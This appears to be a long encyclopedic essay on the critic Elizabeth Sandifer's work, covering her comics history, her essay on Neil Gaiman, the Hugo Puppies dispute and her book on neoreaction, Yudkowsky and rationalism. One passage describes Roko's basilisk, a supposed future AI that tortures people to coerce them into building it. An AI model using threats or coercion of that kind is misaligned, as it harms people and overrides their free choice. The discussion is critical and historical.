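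The first volume runs from Morrison's first professional sales in 1978 to just before the first issue of *Watchmen* in 1986. According to Eruditorum Press' *Book Launch*, it includes the first detailed study of *Captain Clyde* since 1985. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Cuddled Little Vice* (2025) gives the volume's length as 800 pages and dates the printed edition to 2019. Sandifer wanted it to be "alarmingly definitive" and tried to say something about all sixty short stories Moore wrote for the publisher of *2000 AD*. In doing so, she noticed that he refers to Space Invaders three times and apparently to no other video game.

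Her research relies on published material. She told Mindless Ones that if she lived in Britain she could go to conventions, get to know people in the pub afterwards and talk some of them into interviews. She owns nearly all of both writers' comics, but in 2013 she had to do without a fanzine in which Morrison reviewed *Luther Arkwright* because she couldn't find a reasonably priced copy. Some readers complain that the work is difficult, so she wrote a post on how to read it.

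The second volume is about *Watchmen*. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, each of its chapters copies the structure of the matching chapter of the comic. The fourth chapter of *Watchmen* follows Dr Manhattan, who experiences his whole life at once, and Sandifer's fourth chapter jumps around Moore's life in the same way. The title of her post about symmetry may also reflect this plan, since the fifth chapter of *Watchmen* is called "Fearful Symmetry" and its page layouts mirror each other.

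In 2013 Sandifer expected the whole project to take about four years or a bit longer. It has now lasted more than thirteen. She is well into a third volume on the blog, and its sixty-third part, *Was This Your Intended Statement?* (Eruditorum Press), reaches the Occupy protests of 2011, where demonstrators wore the mask from *V for Vendetta*. She hoped to print the second volume as a book in 2025, but a reviewer was still calling it "projected" early in 2026. By then she had added an epilogue as long as many novels.

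### Neil Gaiman and "The Cuddled Little Vice"

The epilogue is about Neil Gaiman, a friend of Moore's who wrote *The Sandman*, a fantasy series about the king of dreams, for DC. Sandifer had long admired him. In Eruditorum Press' *Pop Between Realities, Home in Time For Tea 37 (Sandman)*, an early essay from her *Doctor Who* project, she found it hard to explain why Gaiman was good but had no doubt that he was. In 2014 she planned to devote a fourth volume to *The Sandman*.

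In January 2025 Vulture, the culture site of *New York* magazine, published a report on accusations of sexual assault against Gaiman, some of which had become public the previous summer. Gaiman has denied engaging in any non-consensual sexual activity. Sandifer's essay, which is about 60,000 words long, appeared the next month. She treats the accusations as true, but most of the essay is about his career.

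Sandifer begins with Gaiman's childhood. His father moved the family to East Grinstead in 1965, partly to study at the Scientology centre there, and became the church's main spokesman in Britain. An authorised book about Gaiman describes a happy boy who read everything, but Sandifer finds a darker picture in his fiction. In a passage quoted by The Cultural Gutter's *The Cuddled Little Vice (Sandman)* (2025), she points to the narrator of *Violent Cases*, who is drawn to look like Gaiman. The narrator says he would not want anyone to think he was "a battered child", and Sandifer thinks the denial undermines itself.

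Scientology also connects the essay to the magical war. In Sandifer's account, Moore took his magical theories from Burroughs, who had taken them from L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded the church. Gaiman once said that his parents considered science fiction writing an "incredibly esteemed profession". In an extract on LinkMachineGo's *Neil Gaiman Deep Dive* (2025), Sandifer presents his later science fiction awards as fulfilling his family's vision. The link is suggestive, but many writers who didn't grow up in Scientology also want awards.

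Her reading of "Calliope", a 1990 issue of *The Sandman*, is stronger. In the story, a novelist with writer's block imprisons one of the Muses and rapes her to get ideas. After the accusations against Gaiman, many people treated it as a confession. Sandifer disagrees, because the story lingers on the horror of the novelist's actions and makes a bitter joke of his calling himself a feminist. Gaiman did send photographs of his own office for the artist to copy, but she takes this as a joke about how much trouble he was having with the script. She is disturbed instead that Gaiman hoped to remake his own life by writing *The Sandman* and did not understand what that would involve. A reader can accept "magic" in this sense without believing in spells.

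She is less cautious about a later comic, *Death: The Time of Your Life*, in which fame strains a singer's relationship. Sandifer finds it hard not to see Gaiman's marriage in it, though the passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money offers little evidence beyond the resemblance. The site's reviewer still thought the essay clear-eyed, and preferred it to searching Gaiman's books for incriminating passages or crediting his achievements to other people.

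A former administrator of the Hugo Awards made a similar case in *The Cuddled Little Vice, by Elizabeth Sandifer*, on From the Heart of Europe. He had been a fan of Gaiman's and had corresponded with him. He did not think the Hugos should generally celebrate the previous year's controversies, but he nominated Sandifer's essay because it covered Gaiman's whole career and was not a hatchet job.

Enough others agreed to make it one of six finalists for the 2026 Hugo for Best Related Work, which usually goes to nonfiction. Becoming a finalist did not take many nominations. The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards* (2026) lists 479 nominating ballots in the category and between 31 and 70 nominations for each finalist. Ada Palmer's *Inventing the Renaissance* won, according to LAcon V (2026), the convention that presented the awards in August.

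## From cultural criticism to rationalism and neoreaction

The Hugo Awards had also drawn Sandifer into writing about the far right, eleven years before her essay on Gaiman became a finalist. In early 2015 two groups of science fiction fans published lists of works for their supporters to nominate, and together took over most of the ballot. The writer Brad Torgersen led the Sad Puppies, while Theodore Beale, a far-right writer and editor who calls himself Vox Day, led the more extreme Rabid Puppies. In Eruditorum Press' *The Day Fandom Ended* (2015), Sandifer reported that 87 per cent of Beale's choices had reached the ballot, where they made up 68 per cent of all nominations. She argued that a fandom Beale could control this easily had lost its legitimacy, so voters should give no award in any category.

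Her own figures suggest a less drastic conclusion. She estimated that only about 250 people were responsible, roughly an eighth of those who sent in nominations, so the result reflects the nomination rules more than fandom. Some of her readers preferred to reward good works that weren't on Beale's list wherever there were any. The voters did more or less that in August, and gave no award in five categories.

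Sandifer made a fuller case in *Guided by the Beauty of Their Weapons* (2015), a long essay for left-leaning readers that did not try to win over Beale's supporters. She argued that Torgersen provided a moderate front for a movement that Beale dominated. Black Gate's summary (2015) quotes some of her evidence. In the one category where both men proposed a full list, Beale's nominees reached the ballot. Torgersen also called his list a recommendation, while Beale asked his readers to nominate his choices "precisely as they are". One Black Gate commenter, who had voted with the Sad Puppies, regretted being associated with Beale. Another accused Sandifer of using guilt by association against half of fandom, and rationalists raised the same objection to her work a year later.

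That December she made the essay the title piece of a book. In a revised passage, posted as *Eco, Ur-Fascism, and Dogs*, she says it is a mistake to treat fascism as a set of beliefs that an opponent can refute, because a fascist will produce a thirty-point list of dubious history and claim victory if anyone misses a point. She preferred to interpret the traditions Beale drew on, using Umberto Eco's account of what fascist movements have in common. She was still willing to debate him about books, and on a June 2015 podcast from Pex Lives (2015) the two discussed the merits of Iain Banks's novel *The Wasp Factory* and a story by John C. Wright.

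She was also writing the Super Nintendo Project, a sequel to The Nintendo Project about the next console. In *Will You Even Tell Her if You Decide to Make the Sky Fall*, published by Eruditorum Press in May 2015, she announced its purpose as "a magickal ritual to destroy Gamergate". Gamergate was an online campaign that harassed women in video games while claiming to be about ethics in games journalism. Sandifer cheerfully admitted that the ritual made no sense, and that by refusing to define it she got to decide who won. Her one rule was that a critic cannot simply blow Gamergate up, but has to build it first, piece by piece, and then reveal a flaw that makes it collapse. She tried something close to this the following year with Moldbug, Yudkowsky and Land.

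### An accidental book

Sandifer found her new subject through comics. She was reading H. P. Lovecraft because of *Providence*, Alan Moore's comic about Lovecraft's horror stories, and had begun a modern Lovecraft story. According to *The Beginning of a Short Story*, she put it aside when she got distracted by "accidentally writing a book". Around then, the comics writer Kieron Gillen linked on Twitter to Park MacDougald's essay about Nick Land. In the acknowledgements to *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, she credits the essay with introducing her to Land and says the book is technically Gillen's fault. David Gerard, the main author of an article about Roko's basilisk on the sceptical wiki RationalWiki, begged to see the draft. In a post about the book's Kickstarter, Gerard (2016) says he then spent six months editing and researching the book.

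Each of the book's three subjects became prominent online. Yudkowsky began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, and then founded LessWrong, where the rationalists gathered. He believes an artificial intelligence much smarter than people could destroy humanity, and he co-founded a nonprofit to prevent this. Moldbug commented on Overcoming Bias before starting his own blog, *Unqualified Reservations*. He wanted to replace democracy with a state run for profit by an all-powerful chief executive whom only a board of directors could dismiss. Land, formerly a philosopher at the University of Warwick, moved to China and later wrote *The Dark Enlightenment*, an essay on Moldbug that gave neoreaction its other name.

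Roko's basilisk is named after the LessWrong user who proposed it in 2010. Roko imagined a powerful future AI, meant to be good, that would torture people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Fear of torture would push people to help now. Someone who has never heard of the idea has nothing to fear, so reading about it could be dangerous, like meeting a basilisk's eye. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject.

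In May 2016 Sandifer explained why she wrote about such people, in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*. She called Yudkowsky a crackpot and said she liked crackpots. Her earlier enthusiasms were the Doctor, "a guy who worships a puppet" (Moore, whose snake god Glycon was probably a glove puppet) and William Blake, the poet and engraver who had visions. "Eccentricity is kind of my beat," she wrote. She also admitted that computer science was well outside her field. Her liking for eccentrics fits her career, though she clearly chose these ones partly because they had produced a good horror story.

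The Kickstarter opened at the start of that month and raised about $3,000 in its first eighteen hours, according to Gerard. By the final day, when she posted *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read For a While*, it had passed $13,000 and attracted more backers than any of her earlier campaigns. It ended with 708 backers, who could buy a full-colour edition or one made to look like a conspiracy theorist's homemade magazine. The blogger owlectomy had the ebook by mid-July (*Neoreaction a Basilisk*, 2016).

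The edition for general sale followed in 2017, with six more essays. When she launched the book, Sandifer (2017) called it the best she had written and possibly the best she ever would. The added essays include pieces on Gamergate, Donald Trump, the free-market economists of the Austrian School, and the theory that lizard people secretly run the world. The Gamergate essay starts from Beale's account of events. While planning the lizard essay, she noted in an *Eruditorum Presscast* post that she had written a book about serpents and horror without mentioning Glycon, Moore's snake, and she considered contrasting it with the lizards.

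### Horror, Marx and Blake

The title essay begins from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked". Sandifer asks what is worth thinking about if humanity is doomed, without trying to prove that it is. She reads her three subjects alongside *Paradise Lost*, the television series *Hannibal* and the American horror writer Thomas Ligotti, who thinks it would be better never to have existed. A reviewer on The StoryGraph says the basilisk stands for the ideas that lie just beyond the end of each supremacist utopia and doom it from the outset. Sandifer thinks Land looked for this kind of horror deliberately. She describes him as a pessimist who always wanted to find the end that civilisation was making for itself, and who treats Moldbug as a "perverse ally".

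Sandifer identifies the monster Moldbug avoids as Karl Marx. In an excerpt from the title essay, she compares Moldbug to Jupiter, which astronomers sometimes call a failed star because it has too little mass to ignite. In her account, he asks Marx's questions and starts from many of the same observations, but then makes some huge generalisation and never reaches the obvious conclusion. She later credited the joke to Jack Graham.

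Her argument starts with Moldbug's account of power. He thinks that universities, the press and the civil service decide which opinions are respectable, and he calls them the Cathedral. In his view they push society steadily leftwards, like Cthulhu, the sea monster in Lovecraft's stories. Sandifer accepts that powerful institutions set limits on respectable opinion. But she told Nathan J. Robinson, in *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022), that Moldbug leaves out money. Her example was Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter. His wealth let him take control of a large part of public debate without any university or government department deciding that he should.

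Sandifer supports the comparison with word counts. In more than a million words on his blog, Moldbug uses "Marx" or "Marxism" only 113 times and never discusses Marx's ideas at length, while he mentions Hitler 469 times. One of his last essays never names Marx, even though it argues that America is a communist country in every possible sense of the phrase.

These numbers show that Moldbug neglected Marx, but not that Marx was right. The point about money is more damaging, because Moldbug wants to hand the state to a profit-making company and so should account for what rich people and companies already do with their power. But a neoreactionary could fix this omission without becoming a Marxist. In a passage that Sandifer quotes, Land describes the Cathedral by asking which political favours capitalists pay for and what those favours are worth. She thinks Land is making Moldbug look better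 than he is, but if so, Land also shows that the theory can be corrected without being abandoned.

Sandifer also uses William Blake to answer Moldbug. The book's title imitates Blake's *Europe a Prophecy*, and the snake on the Kickstarter cover comes from that poem's title page. Blake distrusted any system that reduced the world to rules, and one of his best-known villains, Urizen, is a god of reason and law. Sandifer told Robinson that Moldbug treats order as the highest good and despises the whole rebellious tradition in British life, from the Levellers of the Civil War to poets like Blake. She regards many of these rebels as role models. The title of her essay on the Austrian School also inverts one of Blake's lines about oppression.

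As owlectomy summarises the argument, reason needs empathy and imagination to see beyond a small, closed world, and anyone who accepts this must also live with uncertainty. This would apply to Yudkowsky as well as Moldbug. The argument will not persuade a reader who likes order, and Sandifer does not really claim that it should. She called her disagreement with Moldbug "aesthetic, almost primal", and said his ideal society sounded to her like Hell. That seems a fair enough reply to someone who, in her and Robinson's view, hardly tries to justify his own love of order.

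### The complaint from rationalists

While the Kickstarter was running, a blogger called nydwracu, who was active among both rationalists and neoreactionaries, accused Sandifer of smearing Yudkowsky by linking him with neoreaction. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry. She replied that he "is not a neoreactionary", that he had explicitly rejected the philosophy, and that she would apologise for and correct anything that suggested otherwise. She pointed out that the book also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville, and that nobody would conclude from it that Moldbug was a socialist.

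But she conceded that with a title like *Neoreaction a Basilisk* she was "obviously" insinuating something, and she listed the connections she had in mind. Yudkowsky had got his start on Overcoming Bias, where Moldbug was a commenter. The investor Peter Thiel had funded both men. The neoreactionary Michael Anissimov had named his blog More Right in imitation of LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger influenced by Yudkowsky, had written both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and one of its best-known refutations. Former members had also told her that a significant part of LessWrong was openly neoreactionary in its busier days, and that a larger part was willing to take such ideas seriously.

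The list shows that the two movements shared some readers, a website and a rich donor, which is enough to justify discussing them in one book. It doesn't show that rationalist ideas lead to neoreaction, and some of the items count against this. Alexander wrote a refutation of neoreaction, and Moldbug had written about Yudkowsky to reject him. Thiel may have had different reasons for funding the two men. The accounts from former members would matter most, because they suggest that LessWrong was unusually welcoming to neoreactionary views, but Sandifer gives no numbers.

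Not everyone noticed her disclaimer. An admiring Goodreads reviewer (2017) described Land, Moldbug and Yudkowsky as three thinkers influential in neoreactionary circles. A reader who knew only the book's 2017 subtitle, *Essays on and Around the Alt-Right*, could easily make the same assumption.

Sandifer sent review copies to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to attack the book, and collected the responses in *Basilisk a Reaction*. By her account, Yudkowsky told people to stop talking about it and would refer to it only as "[CENSORED]", which delighted her. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a long, partly critical series of posts that led her to strengthen several passages of the manuscript. Another reviewer, psybersecurity, tried seriously to understand the book and disliked it for reasons she considered sensible, though Ligotti's pessimism horrified him. A third parodied her style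 in ten parts but left out the ninth, because Moldbug had never finished part nine of one of his own series. These reviewers gave the book much more attention than strangers gave most of her *Doctor Who* volumes.

### From "one of the good guys" to "weirdo cult leader"

Sandifer ended her 2016 reply by explaining why the book needed Yudkowsky. She considered Moldbug's philosophy indefensible and thought Land was playing a supervillain, so she wanted somebody "who wasn't evil". She thought Yudkowsky was sometimes wrong in ways that deserved condemnation, but also fun and "one of the good guys". She compared him to Ned Stark, the honourable lord in *Game of Thrones* who is beheaded.

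Six years later she described him to Robinson as "frankly a kind of weirdo cult leader". She had already joked in 2016 that he led a cult, but by now the affection had mostly gone. Near the end of the interview she said that all the people she had been describing were very stupid, were taking over the world, and were "very, very evil". Taken literally, this includes him, though she had chosen him because he wasn't evil.

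The news probably explains much of the change. J. D. Vance, then running for the Senate, had praised Yarvin's ideas, and Sandifer saw Thiel, Musk, Yarvin and Yudkowsky as part of one increasingly powerful network. She had good reason to take Yarvin more seriously than she had in 2016. But nothing she told Robinson suggests that Yudkowsky's politics had changed.

Her account of the basilisk changed too. In 2016 she wrote that it had not frightened a huge number of people and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it. In 2022 she said that the "AI cultists, broadly speaking" had all panicked, and that Yudkowsky had screamed in capital letters that talking about the AI would bring it into existence. He did write part of his reply in capitals, but his stated worry was narrower. He thought that thinking in detail about blackmail by a future AI could give it a reason to carry out the threat. Some members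 were distressed, while others could not see what the fuss was about. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the subject kept the story alive. In *Todays xkcd*, a later LessWrong discussion, one reader conceded that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the affair, but thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain after censoring the subject for years. Sandifer's earlier version is closer to the record, though her 2022 remarks deserve some allowance because they come from a spoken interview that the magazine condensed.

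Sandifer was harsher about Scott Alexander. She called him a "gateway to outright fascist ideas" and said she believed he was a racist authoritarian who favoured eugenics. She claimed both that he had said some of this openly and that he was coy about it in public. She quoted nothing he had written, and her most concrete example was a white nationalist slogan that people had posted on a forum for his blog. When *The New York Times* suggested in 2021 that Alexander shared the political scientist Charles Murray's views on race, Alexander called this a falsehood.

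Alexander has since criticised Yarvin too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, he argues that Yarvin lent glamour to Trump's ordinary autocratic tendencies for a political victory and let the movement wear him "as a skinsuit". Sandifer had used the same image for alt-right thinking in her book. She and Alexander still disagree about the early Moldbug, whose schemes for a safer autocracy Alexander found "genuinely interesting" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025).

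### Yudkowsky's fears as science fiction

Sandifer told Robinson that Yudkowsky had no computer science qualifications, had never built an AI, and that his work on AI was science fiction passed off as scholarship. She thought it was good science fiction, and that his line about an AI using people's atoms for something else deserved a Hugo nomination. But she said the work had "nothing to do with" anything happening in AI research.

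She was right that he had no formal qualifications but wrong, even in 2022, about the lack of any connection. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025), Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited his influence. By 2026 senior researchers inside the AI companies, who may be mistaken but know how the technology works, were voicing similar fears. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk.

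Yudkowsky had meanwhile arrived at something like Sandifer's own premise. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for his institute called "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity would not learn to control AI in time. Sandifer instead predicted a "fascism-fueled climate apocalypse" in the announcement for the Institute for Public Knowledge's *Book Talk* (2022), at New York University, and listed an "AI cult leader" among the forces that threatened human survival. Her latest known statement on the subject is that talk, which took place in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
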